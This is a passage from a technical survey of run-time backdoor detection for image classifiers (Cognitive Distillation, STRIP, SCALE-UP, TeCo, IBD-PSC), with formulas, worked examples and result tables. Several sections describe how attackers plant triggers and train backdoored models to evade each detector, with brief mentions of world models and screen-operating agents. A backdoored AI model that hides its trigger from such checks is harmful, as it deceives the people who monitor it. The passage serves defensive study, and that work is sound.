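On clean images, the mask typically covers much of the main object, since the network needs to see much of an object to recognise it. On images with a patch trigger, the mask shrinks to cover just the trigger. More surprisingly, masks were also small for eight attacks whose triggers cover the whole image. The network seemed to have learned only part of each trigger, presumably because that was enough to predict the label.

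Huang and colleagues checked this by training new networks on images that kept the trigger only where the mask was above 0.05 and had the original pixels elsewhere. This cut the triggers to about 40% of the image, yet the attacks worked nearly as well as before, and three worked slightly better. The researchers still used the complete triggers to set off the backdoors, so the experiment shows that a network can learn a backdoor from part of a trigger, but it doesn't show that the same part would be enough to activate it.

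### Detection and false alarms

Huang and colleagues tested Cognitive Distillation on 12 attacks, using six network architectures and three image datasets. Its average AUROC on test images was 0.949. The next-best method they tested, which detects unusual frequencies in the image, reached 0.825. Cognitive Distillation scored 0.934 on full-image blends and above 0.999 on sample-specific triggers made by an encoder network.

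It also scored 0.961 on warps, but these were easier to detect than the ones Nguyen and Tran designed. Huang and colleagues used a much finer grid of displacements because poisoning the data alone did not produce a strong enough backdoor with the original settings. They also left out the randomly warped training images that Nguyen and Tran had used to make the backdoor harder to expose.

To set an alarm threshold, the defender computes masks for some clean images and takes the mean μ and standard deviation σ of their sizes. An input causes an alarm if

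‖m‖₁ ≤ μ − γ · σ

where γ controls how strict the test is. If clean masks had a mean size of 400 and a standard deviation of 100, then with γ = 1 any mask of 300 or less would cause an alarm. Huang and colleagues used γ = 1 and 1% of the clean training images. These are some of the resulting detection rates on CIFAR-10:

| Trigger | VGG-16 | ResNet-18 | MobileNetV2 | PreActResNet-101 | GoogLeNet |
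|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 100% | 100% | 99.8% | 44.0% | 94.6% |
| Full-image blend | 92.8% | 99.8% | 97.4% | 97.4% | 37.6% |
| Repeating wave pattern | 39.0% | 99.8% | 83.2% | 93.4% | 88.2% |
| Warp | 92.8% | 99.4% | 98.2% | 78.6% | 99.8% |

The results varied widely between networks, which the averages don't show. The test caught every patch on two networks but fewer than half on PreActResNet-101, and no network was the hardest for all four triggers. A defender could not tell from these results how well the test would work on a new model.

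The false-alarm rate was between about 11% and 17% for ten of the eleven attacks on CIFAR-10. The threshold largely explains this, because about 16% of values in a normal distribution lie more than one standard deviation below the mean. If mask sizes are normally distributed, raising γ to 2 would reduce the rate to about 2%, but the test would miss more attacks. For the remaining attack, which uses optimised noise, the false-alarm rate was 33% to 37%. STRIP also raised more false alarms than usual on this attack, so the masks may not be the only cause.

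These false-alarm rates would be a serious burden in practice. In these tests 5% of the inputs carried a trigger, far more than a deployed system is likely to see. Even at that share, 1,000 inputs would produce 50 correct alarms and about 138 false ones for the patch trigger on ResNet-18. Each check also takes 100 optimisation steps, each with a forward and a backward pass through the network, whereas a gradient map needs only one pass in each direction.

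### Clean images with small masks

Some clean images have small masks because the network has learned a shortcut. Huang and colleagues trained classifiers on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs labelled for 40 attributes, and selected the 0.5% of images with the smallest masks for each attribute. For the gender classifier, blond hair and heavy makeup were strongly over-represented among these images. Both are known shortcuts in CelebA, where a network can often predict gender from hair colour or makeup with little other information.

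Huang and colleagues present this as a second use for the method, since it can expose biases in a dataset. It is a drawback in a run-time test, however, because mask size cannot distinguish a shortcut from a backdoor. Both let a small part of the image decide the prediction. A face-recognition system using this test might also repeatedly stop people with some distinctive feature by mistake, while rarely stopping anyone else.

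### Attackers who know about the test

An attacker can try to enlarge the mask by using a bigger or more visible trigger, but in Huang and colleagues' experiments this worked only once the trigger was about as large as the main object in the picture. A weaker trigger can also escape detection, because the network then needs more of the image to reach the same output, but weaker triggers fail more often. Blends became hard to detect when the pattern's strength fell below 2%.

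Huang and colleagues also tried adding a training penalty that pushed the network to respond evenly to all pixels of a triggered image. The AUROC stayed above 0.8 for patches and blends. Masks grew for triggers that change the style of the whole image, but those attacks then succeeded at most 40% of the time.

That is only one way to train a network to evade the test, and the method is designed for attackers who can poison the data but do not control training. An attacker who controls training can produce a model whose explanations hide the trigger. *Backdooring Explainable Machine Learning* demonstrated this for three families of saliency methods.

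## STRIP: blending an input with other images and measuring how much the prediction varies

STRIP (short for "strong intentional perturbation") overlays an input with different clean images, one at a time, and measures how uncertain the model's predictions become. If the input contains a dominant trigger, the predictions should stay confident. Gao and colleagues designed the test to need only the model's class probabilities and a small set of clean images, which can be unlabeled. STRIP doesn't use saliency maps, so training a model to produce misleading ones does not help an attacker evade it.

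### Computing the score

For an input x, STRIP draws N clean images at random and overlays each of them on a copy of x. Gao and colleagues mostly used N = 100. The model classifies every blend, and STRIP computes the Shannon entropy of each prediction, a standard measure of uncertainty:

Hₙ = − Σᵢ yᵢ · log₂ yᵢ

Here yᵢ is the probability that the model gives to class i for the n-th blend, and the sum runs over all classes. The entropy is 0 if one class gets all the probability and 1 bit if two classes get half each. With ten classes it can reach 3.32 bits, when all ten are equally likely. The score of the input is the average over the blends:

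H = (1/N) · Σₙ Hₙ

STRIP raises an alarm if H is at or below a threshold.

Suppose the input is a handwritten 8, the attacker's target class is 7, and STRIP uses only four blends. With invented probabilities, the calculation might look like this:

| Overlaid digit | Prediction for the clean 8 | Entropy | Prediction for the 8 with the trigger | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 (0.98) or 8 (0.02) | 0.141 | 7 (0.999) or 8 (0.001) | 0.011 |
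| 3 | 3 (0.90) or 8 (0.10) | 0.469 | 7 (0.999) or 8 (0.001) | 0.011 |
| 0 | 0 (0.999) or 8 (0.001) | 0.011 | 7 (0.999) or 8 (0.001) | 0.011 |
| 7 | 8 (0.97) or 7 (0.03) | 0.194 | 7 (0.999) or 8 (0.001) | 0.011 |
| Average | | 0.204 | | 0.011 |

In one of their digit tests, Gao and colleagues used a threshold of 0.026 for a false-alarm rate of 1%. At that threshold, the triggered 8 would cause an alarm and the clean one would not.

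Blending the clean 8 with a 0 changed the prediction from 8 to 0, as one would hope for a clean input, but added almost nothing to the score because the model was confident in its new answer. STRIP measures how uncertain each prediction is, not how much the predictions differ from each other. Gao and colleagues introduce the method by plotting which digits the model predicts for 1,000 blends of the same input, but their score does not use that spread. This usually matters little in practice, since a mixture of two objects tends to produce an uncertain prediction. But a model that confidently predicted whichever object was more visible would get scores near zero on clean inputs and cause constant false alarms.

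Handwritten digits come closer to this problem than the other images in the study. Clean digits averaged only about 0.19 bits, roughly the entropy of a 97-to-3 split between two classes. CIFAR-10 images averaged about 1 bit, the entropy of an even split, so there is much less room to set a threshold for the digits.

### How the images are added

Gao and colleagues combined the images with addWeighted, an OpenCV function that multiplies each image by its own weight and adds the results. Their paper does not give the weights. *Detecting Backdoor in Deep Neural Networks via Intentional Adversarial Perturbations* (2021) describes the other images as "directly added" to the input, which suggests a weight of 1 for both. The *input_filtering* module in TrojanZoo, a software library for backdoor research, sets its blending parameter to 0.5 by default.

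The weights must make the overlaid image strong enough to disrupt a clean input but weak enough to leave a trigger working. For example, a white trigger pixel (value 255) may sit in a corner where the overlaid digit image is black (value 0). If both images have a weight of 1, the pixel stays at 255. If both have a weight of 0.5, it drops to about 128, and the trigger loses half its contrast. If the overlaid image has too little weight, a clean input stays easy to recognise and its entropy stays low.

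The overlaid images don't have to resemble the input. In *Design and Evaluation of a Multi-Domain Trojan Detection Method*, a follow-up that also covers text and audio, Gao, Kim and colleagues (2019) blended CIFAR-10 inputs with traffic signs and traffic-sign inputs with CIFAR-10 images. The test still caught every triggered image. The defender still needs clean images from the actual task to set the threshold.

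The sample version of STRIP in BackdoorMBTI's *Adding New Defenses* guide adds random noise to the image instead of overlaying another image. Noise makes an image harder to recognise but, unlike a second photograph, gives the model no evidence for another class. Results published under the name STRIP may therefore come from different tests.

### Setting the threshold

Gao and colleagues assumed that the scores of clean inputs follow a normal distribution. The defender then needs only their mean μ and standard deviation σ. In a normal distribution, 1% of values lie more than 2.33 standard deviations below the mean, so the threshold for a 1% false-alarm rate is

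μ − 2.33 · σ

For a small patch trigger on CIFAR-10, the clean scores had a mean of 0.97 and a standard deviation of 0.30. This gives 0.97 − 2.33 × 0.30 ≈ 0.27. The paper gives 0.28, and rounding probably explains the difference.

The assumption of a normal distribution seems reasonable for CIFAR-10. The lowest score among the 2,000 clean images was 0.029, and a normal distribution with the same mean and standard deviation would put about two of them at or below that value. The assumption works less well for the digits with the square trigger, where the mean was 0.196 and the standard deviation 0.074. The fitted curve puts about 0.4% of clean digits below zero, although entropy cannot be negative. When Gao and colleagues tried a false-alarm rate of 0.05%, the threshold was negative, so the test could never have raised an alarm. They left that setting out of their results.

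A poor fit matters because the threshold depends on the lowest scores, where a curve that fits most of the data well can still be wrong. Gao and colleagues list the false-alarm rates they chose in advance rather than the share of clean images that scored below the threshold, so those rates are wrong if the curve is wrong.

In the follow-up, Gao and colleagues set the threshold by ranking the clean scores instead of fitting a normal curve to them. For a 1% false-alarm rate with 2,000 clean inputs, the threshold is the 20th-lowest score. On German traffic signs, ranking gave a threshold of 0.083 at 1%, close to the 0.081 from the curve in the original study. At 0.5% the gap was wider, with 0.059 from ranking and 0.034 from the curve, though the two studies used different triggers and overlaid images.

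Ranking also has a weakness, because a strict threshold depends on a handful of unusual inputs. In one text task, a few clean inputs happened to have extremely low entropy. At false-alarm rates of 0.5% and 1%, they lowered the threshold so much that the test missed a large share of the inputs with certain triggers. Raising the false-alarm rate to 5% brought the miss rate below 3% for every trigger. Gao and colleagues note that a larger calibration set would also help.

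BackdoorBench, a benchmark for backdoor attacks and defences, sets the threshold differently again. According to its *detection_infer.strip* documentation, it records the lowest and highest entropy among the clean samples and flags any input outside that range. The false-alarm rate then depends on the number of clean samples. A new clean input has about a 2% chance of falling outside the range of 100 others, but only a 0.1% chance with 2,000. This version also flags inputs with unusually high entropy, which the original test lets through.

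### Results on the original triggers

Gao and colleagues ran five main tests, each with 2,000 clean and 2,000 triggered images. The table gives the miss rate at three false-alarm rates:

| Images | Trigger | Misses at 2% false alarms | At 1% | At 0.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | Nine-pixel square | 1.1% | 1.85% | Not reported |
| Handwritten digits | Heart | 0% | 0% | 1.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | Small patch | 0% | 0% | 0% |
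| CIFAR-10 | Large pattern | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| German traffic signs | Small patch | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Gao and colleagues report in their abstract an overall miss rate below 1% at a false-alarm rate of 1%. This is true of the average across the five tests, 0.37%. They also write that a 1% false-alarm rate always kept misses below 1%, but their result for the square contradicts this.

The misses may be due to the small digit classifier. When Gao and colleagues planted the same square in a deeper network, STRIP missed no triggered digits at a 1% false-alarm rate. On CIFAR-10, it missed 0.6% of inputs with the large pattern in a shallow network and none in the deeper one. They suggest that a deeper network learns the trigger more firmly and reacts more strongly when an overlay disturbs a clean image. Both effects would widen the gap between the scores of clean and triggered inputs.

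Some of STRIP's misses are also harmless. Gao and colleagues examined ten triggered images that STRIP had missed on the shallow CIFAR-10 network and found that six had not fooled the classifier. A trigger that doesn't change the prediction for the original image is unlikely to keep the prediction constant across blends of that image.

On CIFAR-10 and the traffic signs, the scores of clean and triggered images did not overlap. With the small patch on CIFAR-10, every triggered image scored below 0.00000001, while the lowest clean score was 0.029. Gao and colleagues therefore report 0% for both kinds of error. But a new clean image could score lower than all 2,000 they tested. With no false alarms in 2,000 images, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 0.15% (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval).

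Planting several backdoors in one model had little effect on STRIP's accuracy. Gao and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 model with ten triggers, one for each class, and STRIP separated clean from triggered images perfectly for most triggers. The highest miss rate was 0.1%, at a false-alarm rate of 0.5%. When ten triggers targeted the same class, STRIP made no errors.

Gao and colleagues had backdoored all of these models themselves, with triggers that worked almost every time. The follow-up also tested STRIP on a traffic-sign model that another group had published, whose trigger, a 2-by-2-pixel white square, worked on 97.44% of images. STRIP missed 7.30% of the triggered images at a false-alarm rate of 3%, and 5.95% at a rate of 5%. Gao and colleagues attribute the misses to the weaker trigger and argue that an attacker who weakens a trigger to avoid detection gives up much of its value, but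 a success rate above 97% would satisfy most attackers.

### Faint and large triggers

STRIP detected even faint triggers in one experiment, although blending dilutes them further. Gao and colleagues made a patch for CIFAR-10 partly transparent and trained a separate model for each of five transparency levels, from 50% to 90%. At a false-alarm rate of 0.5%, STRIP missed no triggered images up to 80% transparency and 0.10% of them at 90%, where the patch was almost invisible but still worked on 99.93% of images. A network trained on a faint trigger evidently learns to respond to a weak signal, and enough of that signal remains after blending.

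STRIP also worked when the trigger covered the whole image. The test used Chen and colleagues' Hello Kitty cartoon at 70% transparency. STRIP again made no errors, although the lowest clean score, 0.0035, was very close to the highest triggered score, 0.0024. Unlike SentiNet, STRIP does not have to find the trigger or cut it out.

*Deep Learning Backdoors* (2020) is more pessimistic. It argues that STRIP works if the trigger is in a corner but fails if the trigger overlaps the main object, because the overlaid image then changes the trigger's texture. This explanation is plausible, particularly for handwritten digits, where the corners are black and an overlay barely changes them. But the claim doesn't hold in general, since STRIP detected the Hello Kitty pattern even though it overlapped everything in the picture. Detection depends on whether the model still recognises the trigger after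 the overlay has altered it.

### Number of blends and speed

STRIP takes more computation as the number of blends increases. Gao and colleagues tried 2 to 100 blends for the small patch on German traffic signs and found that around 10 were enough to separate all clean images from all triggered ones.

A defender has no triggered images and so cannot repeat this experiment, but can measure the standard deviation of the clean scores as N grows. Part of that standard deviation comes from the random choice of overlays. Averaging over more blends reduces this part, but not the part that comes from real differences between inputs. Gao and colleagues recommend increasing N until the standard deviation levels off. On the traffic signs, this rule also gave an N of about 10.

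With N = 10, making the blends took 0.1 milliseconds and classifying them took 6.025 milliseconds on a Tesla K80 graphics card. An ordinary prediction took 4.63 milliseconds, so the test more than doubles the total time, to about 10.8 milliseconds, unless the defender runs the blends in parallel with the original input. That is well under the 100-millisecond limit for a self-driving car, which SentiNet far exceeds.

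However, the speed and the main detection results come from different settings. The miss rates in the table are for 100 blends, which would take around 60 milliseconds if the time grows in proportion to the number of blends. Ten blends were enough for an opaque patch on traffic signs, where the gap between the scores was wide, but they may not be enough for a faint trigger or a less accurate model. The defender also has to recompute the threshold for the chosen N, because the spread of clean scores changes with N.

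### Weaker results in other tests

Other researchers have found STRIP less reliable. *Detecting Backdoor in Deep Neural Networks via Intentional Adversarial Perturbations* reports STRIP detection rates of 96.32% on CIFAR-10, 73.95% on German traffic signs and 63.40% on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothes. These figures call for some caution because the paper was comparing STRIP with its own method, but the traffic-sign result is far below the 100% that Gao and colleagues found. The paper attributes the misses to the overlay, which alters the whole input and can leave a triggered image with about the same entropy as a clean one.

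*When the World Lies* (2026) applied STRIP to world models, networks that predict how a system's surroundings will develop so that the system can choose its actions. Comparing the actions chosen for different blends gave an AUROC of 1.00 for a patch trigger but only 0.72 for an additive trigger, because blending weakened the additive trigger's effect on the actions. Comparing the model's internal representations of the blends instead raised the AUROC for the additive trigger to 1.00. Ordinary STRIP, which compares only outputs, would miss a trigger that leaves a clear trace inside the model but no longer controls the output after blending.

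The kind of trigger mattered even more for agents that operate a computer through its screen, where *IDEA* (2026) found that STRIP caught 93.7% of patch triggers but at most 16.9% of any other kind.

### Why source-specific triggers defeat blending

Blending weakens the source-class features that a source-specific trigger depends on. For example, an attacker could use cover images to train a traffic-sign model that classifies a stop sign with a yellow sticker as a speed-limit sign, but classifies other signs correctly even with the sticker.

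STRIP now overlays a yield sign on the stop sign with the sticker. The sticker is still visible, but the stop sign's features are weaker and mixed with those of a yield sign. A sticker on a yield sign does not lead this model to predict "speed limit". The blend contains evidence for "stop", "yield" and "speed limit", so the prediction is about as uncertain as for a clean input.

Tang and colleagues tested STRIP on German traffic signs with a trigger that works only on images from one source class. The entropy of the triggered images overlapped so much with that of the clean ones that STRIP could not reliably separate them. The overlap was smaller on CIFAR-10, and they attribute this to the number of classes. An overlaid image from the source class supplies the features that the trigger needs. If every class has the same number of images, about 10 of 100 overlaid images come from the source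 class on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, but only two or three do on the traffic signs, which have 43.

They then overlaid only images from the source class, an advantage no real defender would have. This helped, but on traffic signs STRIP still had to flag 54.2% of clean images to catch 95% of triggered ones. Overlays from the wrong class are therefore not the only cause of the failure. Even two signs of the same class differ in position, lighting and background, so adding them together can destroy features that the model relies on.

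Gao and colleagues had tried an easier source-specific trigger themselves. Seven of the ten CIFAR-10 classes were source classes, so most overlays came from a class on which the trigger worked. It succeeded on 98.20% of images from those classes, compared with 19.7% of ships and 12.4% of trucks. Triggered and clean images had visibly different entropies, and they thought a defender who already had some triggered images could use this difference. They did not claim that STRIP would work without such images, and they listed source-specific triggers as an unsolved problem.

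They also argue that these attacks are less attractive, since an attacker who only wants to change the prediction for particular inputs could alter those inputs directly, without tampering with the model. This underestimates the threat, because a sticker that makes the model classify only stop signs as speed-limit signs is as dangerous on the road as one that works on every sign.

### Training the entropy gap away

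An attacker who knows about STRIP can train the model to make uncertain predictions on blended triggered images. Gao and colleagues tried this on CIFAR-10. The trigger still worked on 99.95% of unblended images, and accuracy on clean images was 86.61%, close to the 87.34% of the ordinary backdoored model. But STRIP's scores for clean and triggered images were so similar that no threshold could separate them.

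Gao and colleagues reply that the defender could still notice something wrong with the model. The training had made its predictions uncertain for blends in general, including blends of two clean images. Clean scores were always above 3.0 bits, close to the maximum of 3.32, and no longer followed a normal distribution. In the ordinary model with the same trigger, their mean had been 1.11. A defender would see this while setting the threshold, before the model had processed any triggered input. The same pattern appeared on the traffic signs.

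This works well against an attack that pushes clean scores almost to the maximum. A more moderate rise would be harder to judge, because the defender has no backdoor-free version of the model for comparison and normal scores vary a lot between tasks, from about 0.19 bits for the digits to 1.11 for CIFAR-10. An attacker may also be able to keep clean scores unchanged. *When the World Lies* describes a backdoored model that represents blended triggered inputs as if they were clean, while the unblended trigger still works. Such training doesn't push the model to become less certain about clean blends, so their entropy could look normal.

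## SCALE-UP and related tests: changing the input or the model instead of blending

STRIP performs poorly on triggers spread thinly over the whole image. In *SCALE-UP*, Guo, Li and colleagues (2023) tested it on CIFAR-10 and got an AUROC of 0.989 for a patch, but 0.475 for a warp and 0.498 for sample-specific triggers, no better than guessing. On Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, the corresponding figures were 0.959, 0.501 and 0.471.

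The likely reason is that blending destroys these triggers. An overlaid photograph adds unwarped outlines on top of the warped ones, and it changes each pixel much more than the faint noise of a sample-specific trigger does. A patch is compact and usually has strong contrast, so it is easier to recognise under an overlay.

Later tests therefore don't use a second image. SCALE-UP brightens the input, TeCo corrupts it in many ways, and IBD-PSC changes the model instead of the input.

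### SCALE-UP: brightening the image

Earlier work had suggested that a backdoor works as well or better when the trigger's pixel values increase. A defender does not know where the trigger is, so SCALE-UP multiplies every pixel in the image. Pixel values run from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and the test cuts any result above 1 back to 1. The score, called scaled prediction consistency (SPC), is the share of brightened copies that keep the original label:

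SPC(x) = (1/|S|) · Σₙ I{C(n · x) = C(x)}

Here C(x) is the model's label for x, S is the set of multipliers, |S| is how many there are, and I is 1 if the two labels match and 0 otherwise. Guo and colleagues suggest the multipliers 3, 5, 7, 9 and 11. With invented labels, the test might go like this for a photograph of a frog, where the attacker's target class is "ship":

| Multiplier | Pixel of 0.05 becomes | Pixel of 0.20 becomes | Label without trigger | Label with trigger |
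|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (original) | 0.05 | 0.20 | Frog | Ship |
| 3 | 0.15 | 0.60 | Frog | Ship |
| 5 | 0.25 | 1 | Bird | Ship |
| 7 | 0.35 | 1 | Airplane | Ship |
| 9 | 0.45 | 1 | Airplane | Ship |
| 11 | 0.55 | 1 | Airplane | Airplane |

The clean frog keeps its label in one copy out of five and scores 0.2. The triggered frog scores 0.8. With a threshold of 0.6, SCALE-UP flags only the triggered frog.

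Brightening suits faint triggers because it enlarges the difference between a triggered image and its clean version. If noise changes a pixel by 0.01, tripling the pixel values increases that change to 0.03, as long as the pixel stays below 1. An equal blend with another image would shrink the change to 0.005. Warps also survive because brightening doesn't move pixels.

On CIFAR-10, SCALE-UP reached an AUROC of 0.918 for warps (0.925 with some clean images) and 0.945 for sample-specific triggers. For the patch it scored 0.971, slightly below STRIP. To test whether any disturbance would work, Guo and colleagues added increasing amounts of random noise instead of brightening the images. That version scored 0.939 for the patch but only 0.497 for warps and 0.421 for sample-specific triggers.

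Unlike STRIP, the test needs only the model's labels. When the brightened copies ran together in one batch, checking an image took about 5% longer than an ordinary prediction.

### Clean images that keep their label

With five multipliers, the score can only be 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1, which limits the false-alarm rates a defender can choose. If 8% of clean images keep their label in all five copies, the strictest threshold that can still raise an alarm flags 8% of clean images. The defender can get a lower rate only by never raising an alarm. This happened in *IDEA*, where a target false-alarm rate of 1% pushed the threshold to the maximum score.

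Using more multipliers makes the score finer. *Backdoor Secrets Unveiled* (Pal, Yao and colleagues, 2024) used the eleven multipliers from 2 to 12, which gives twelve possible scores. But clean images whose label never changes still share the top score with the triggered ones.

Pal and colleagues found that many such images show dark objects, which keep their shape when everything around them turns white. Others turned completely white, and the network happened to give a blank image the same label as the original. They also found the opposite error, which occurred when a trigger disappeared, either because clipping erased it or because it merged with a background that had become just as bright.

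Some classes contain more of these stable images than others, so Guo and colleagues offer a version of the test that adjusts for class. The defender computes the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the SPC for clean images of each class, then uses the values for the class that the model predicts. The paper prints the adjusted score as SPC(x) − μ/σ, but this looks like a slip for the usual normalisation:

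(SPC(x) − μ) / σ

Suppose clean airplanes average 0.7 and clean frogs 0.2, both with a standard deviation of 0.2. An image with an SPC of 0.8 then gets an adjusted score of 0.5 if the model labels it an airplane and 3 if the model labels it a frog. The printed formula would give −2.7 and −0.2. (The paper also mentions balancing the formula's "two terms" without explaining how, so the code may do something different again.)

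The adjustment raised the average AUROC over six attacks on CIFAR-10 only slightly, from 0.928 to 0.933. It also needs many clean images. Guo and colleagues used 100 per class, and at that rate Tiny ImageNet requires 20,000.

SCALE-UP wrongly flags clean images from the target class more often than clean images from other classes. Hou, Feng and colleagues (2024) measured both rates on CIFAR-10 in *IBD-PSC*. With a patch backdoor, SCALE-UP flagged 72.74% of clean target-class images and 29.00% of clean images from other classes. With sample-specific triggers, the figures were 93.93% and 20.70%. This may be because a backdoored network tends to assign distorted images to the target class, so clean images already in that class keep their label.

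Adjusting SPC for the predicted class is an awkward remedy because a successful trigger makes the model predict the target class, so the triggered image is compared with clean images of that class. If those clean images have an average SPC of 0.9 with a standard deviation of 0.2, a triggered image with the maximum SPC of 1 gets an adjusted score of only 0.5.

### What the theorem covers

Guo and colleagues support the test with a theorem. As the number of poisoned training images approaches the number of clean ones, it states, the model assigns a triggered image to the target class whatever the multiplier. The proof treats the network as a kernel regression, which predicts a weighted average of the training labels. For an input x, the training image xᵢ has the weight

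K(x, xᵢ) = exp(−2γ · ‖x − xᵢ‖²)

where γ is a positive constant, so similar images count most. If half the training images are poisoned, the target class wins whenever the brightened input lies closer to the poisoned images than to the clean ones. One would expect this, since they share the trigger.

But brightening changes the trigger too. The proof handles this by assuming that certain differences between the trigger and the clean images average out to about zero, which may not hold. For example, if a dark grey trigger pixel has a value of 0.3 where the clean images have 0.5, tripling it gives 0.9. That is 0.6 away from the trigger in the poisoned training images but only 0.4 away from the clean images, so the brightened trigger looks more like a clean image.

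The theorem also applies only to patches and blends, so it cannot explain the good results on warps, and it leaves out clipping. Attackers also don't usually poison half the data. Guo and colleagues poisoned 5% to 10% in their main experiments. The support for SCALE-UP therefore comes from experiments. When they poisoned 0.4% with a patch, the trigger worked on fewer than 70% of images, but SCALE-UP still detected the successful ones with an AUROC above 0.95.

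An attacker who controls training can defeat SCALE-UP. When Guo and colleagues tried this, its AUROC fell to 0.467, but they say a little random noise then stops the trigger from working. They also report that SCALE-UP may fail on simple tasks, such as classifying handwritten digits or German traffic signs, perhaps because networks learn the clean images so thoroughly that brightening does not change their labels either.

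### TeCo: comparing different kinds of damage

STRIP and SCALE-UP both flag inputs whose predictions are too stable. *Detecting Backdoors During the Inference Stage Based on Corruption Robustness Consistency* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) introduced TeCo, which flags inputs whose predictions are stable under some kinds of damage and fragile under others. TeCo uses a standard set of 15 image corruptions, including noise, blur and compression, each at five levels of severity. For each corruption, it raises the severity until the label changes and records that level, or 6 if the label never changes. The score is the standard deviation of the 15 recorded numbers, and TeCo flags the input if the score is high.

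With only five corruptions, a clean image might give 3, 4, 3, 4 and 3, a standard deviation of about 0.5. If two corruptions erase the trigger and the other three leave it intact, a triggered image might give 1, 6, 6, 2 and 6, a standard deviation of about 2.2.

TeCo therefore does not need a trigger to be dominant. A trigger that survived every corruption would produce fifteen 6s and a standard deviation of zero, so TeCo would pass the image as clean.

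TeCo needs neither clean images nor probabilities to compute its score. On CIFAR-10 with a PreActResNet-18 network, its AUROC ranged from 0.868 to 0.953 across the seven attacks Liu and colleagues tried, while STRIP's ranged from 0.283 to 0.973. TeCo's worst result was 0.682, for a simple patch on a small transformer.

The main drawback is the amount of computation. Testing one image may take up to 75 runs of the model, one for each combination of corruption and severity. *BeniFul* (2024) gives the figure as 80, compared with 100 for STRIP and 10 for SCALE-UP. Liu and colleagues found that using fewer severity levels made little difference on most datasets, and a single level would take only 15 runs.

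Liu and colleagues also trained models to evade TeCo. When the trigger was a patch, this training cut the attack's success rate from 95% to between 30% and 74%. It worked better with a sample-specific trigger. One version reduced TeCo's AUROC from 0.868 to 0.591, and the trigger still succeeded on about 92% of images. They stress that the method was unreliable. On German traffic signs and on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, TeCo's AUROC stayed at about 0.91.

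### IBD-PSC: amplifying the model

Clipping limits SCALE-UP because a pixel cannot be brighter than white. A model's parameters have no such ceiling, so Hou and colleagues amplify those instead. They use the batch normalisation layers, which many image classifiers contain. Such a layer standardises each feature a with a mean μ and standard deviation σ, then rescales it with two learned parameters, γ and β:

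b = γ · (a − μ) / √(σ² + ε) + β

The small constant ε prevents division by zero. IBD-PSC multiplies γ and β by 1.5 in the last few of these layers. To decide how many, the defender starts with the last layer and adds earlier ones until the amplified model misclassifies more than 60% of a small set of clean images. The defender then makes four more models, each with one more amplified layer than the one before.

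The score of an input is the average confidence of these five models in the label the original model gave it. A score above 0.9 triggers an alarm. If the five confidences are 0.70, 0.40, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.10, the score is 0.30 and the input passes. If all five are above 0.95, as one would expect for an input with a backdoor trigger, the input is flagged.

Hou and colleagues explain this with their own theorem. If the features in a layer follow a mixture of normal distributions, amplifying that layer enough makes a backdoored model assign every input to the target class. This changes the predictions for clean images but not for triggered ones, which the model already assigns to that class. In practice, amplifying a single layer can require an unreasonably large factor, so they amplify several layers slightly.

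By the same argument, the test should also raise false alarms on clean images of the target class, because their label would not change either. The false alarm rate depended on the trigger. IBD-PSC flagged 0.20% of these images in a model with a patch backdoor and 69.20% in a model with a warp backdoor. In the warp-backdoored model, it flagged 8.16% of clean images from other classes.

IBD-PSC still performed very well overall, with an AUROC of at least 0.972 for all seven attacks in the main CIFAR-10 comparison. When Hou and colleagues trained models to keep predictions on clean images stable under amplification, the AUROC stayed above 0.93 except for one warping attack, where it was 0.819. They attribute this robustness to how the test chooses its layers, which usually differ from the ones the attacker prepared. Unlike SCALE-UP and TeCo, IBD-PSC requires the model's weights, and it does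 not apply directly to networks without batch normalisation, such as most transformers.

### How the tests compare in other hands

Each new test did best in the paper that introduced it, so results from other researchers are more informative. In *TED++*, Le, Zhang and colleagues (2025) compared STRIP, SCALE-UP and IBD-PSC with their own new method, although two of them had also worked on IBD-PSC. The table lists their AUROC figures for CIFAR-10 beside those from the earlier papers, though the networks and exact triggers differ somewhat between studies.

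| Trigger | Tested by | STRIP | SCALE-UP | TeCo | IBD-PSC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | Guo and colleagues | 0.989 | 0.971 | – | – |
| Patch | Liu and colleagues | 0.790 | – | 0.911 | – |
| Patch | Hou and colleagues | 0.931 | 0.962 | 0.998 | 1.000 |
| Patch | Le and colleagues | 0.641 | 0.964 | – | 0.996 |
| Full-image blend | Liu and colleagues | 0.726 | – | 0.935 | – |
| Full-image blend | Hou and colleagues | 0.453 | 0.644 | 0.675 | 0.998 |
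| Full-image blend | Le and colleagues | 0.739 | 0.688 | – | 0.995 |
| Warp | Guo and colleagues | 0.475 | 0.918 | – | – |
| Warp | Liu and colleagues | 0.395 | – | 0.915 | – |
| Warp | Hou and colleagues | 0.469 | 0.672 | 0.923 | 0.984 |
| Warp | Le and colleagues | 0.456 | 0.725 | – | 0.974 |
| Sample-specific noise | Guo and colleagues | 0.498 | 0.945 | – | – |
| Sample-specific noise | Liu and colleagues | 0.364 | – | 0.868 | – |
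| Sample-specific noise | Hou and colleagues | 0.364 | 0.942 | 0.901 | 1.000 |
| Source-specific patch | Le and colleagues | 0.460 | 0.600 | – | 0.834 |

All four studies found that STRIP cannot detect warps. SCALE-UP's good result on sample-specific noise was replicated, but its score on warps fell from 0.918 to about 0.7. It also did poorly on blends, where clipping can erase the trigger.

Source-specific triggers remain hard to detect. Guo and colleagues reported an AUROC of 0.971 for SCALE-UP on such a trigger, but Le and colleagues got 0.600 with the kind that Tang and colleagues designed. IBD-PSC scored 0.834 on CIFAR-10 but only 0.488 on German traffic signs. All three tests were close to chance on both datasets when the trigger was both source-specific and different for each image.

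Results for STRIP vary too much to rely on a single study. Its AUROC for a patch ranges from 0.641 to 0.989. For another attack, in which a network generates a different visible trigger for each image, Liu and colleagues got 0.283 on CIFAR-10, Hou and colleagues 0.962 and Le and colleagues 0.987. The model under test may explain part of this variation, since Liu and colleagues got 0.944 for the same attack on a large transformer trained on ImageNet.

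A high AUROC can also go with many false alarms. Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *RPP*, ran the tests with their recommended settings on CIFAR-10 training images, to find the poisoned ones before training a final model. They made the data unbalanced, so that one class had 2 or 100 times as many images as each of the other nine. Each cell gives the detection rate followed by the false-alarm rate:

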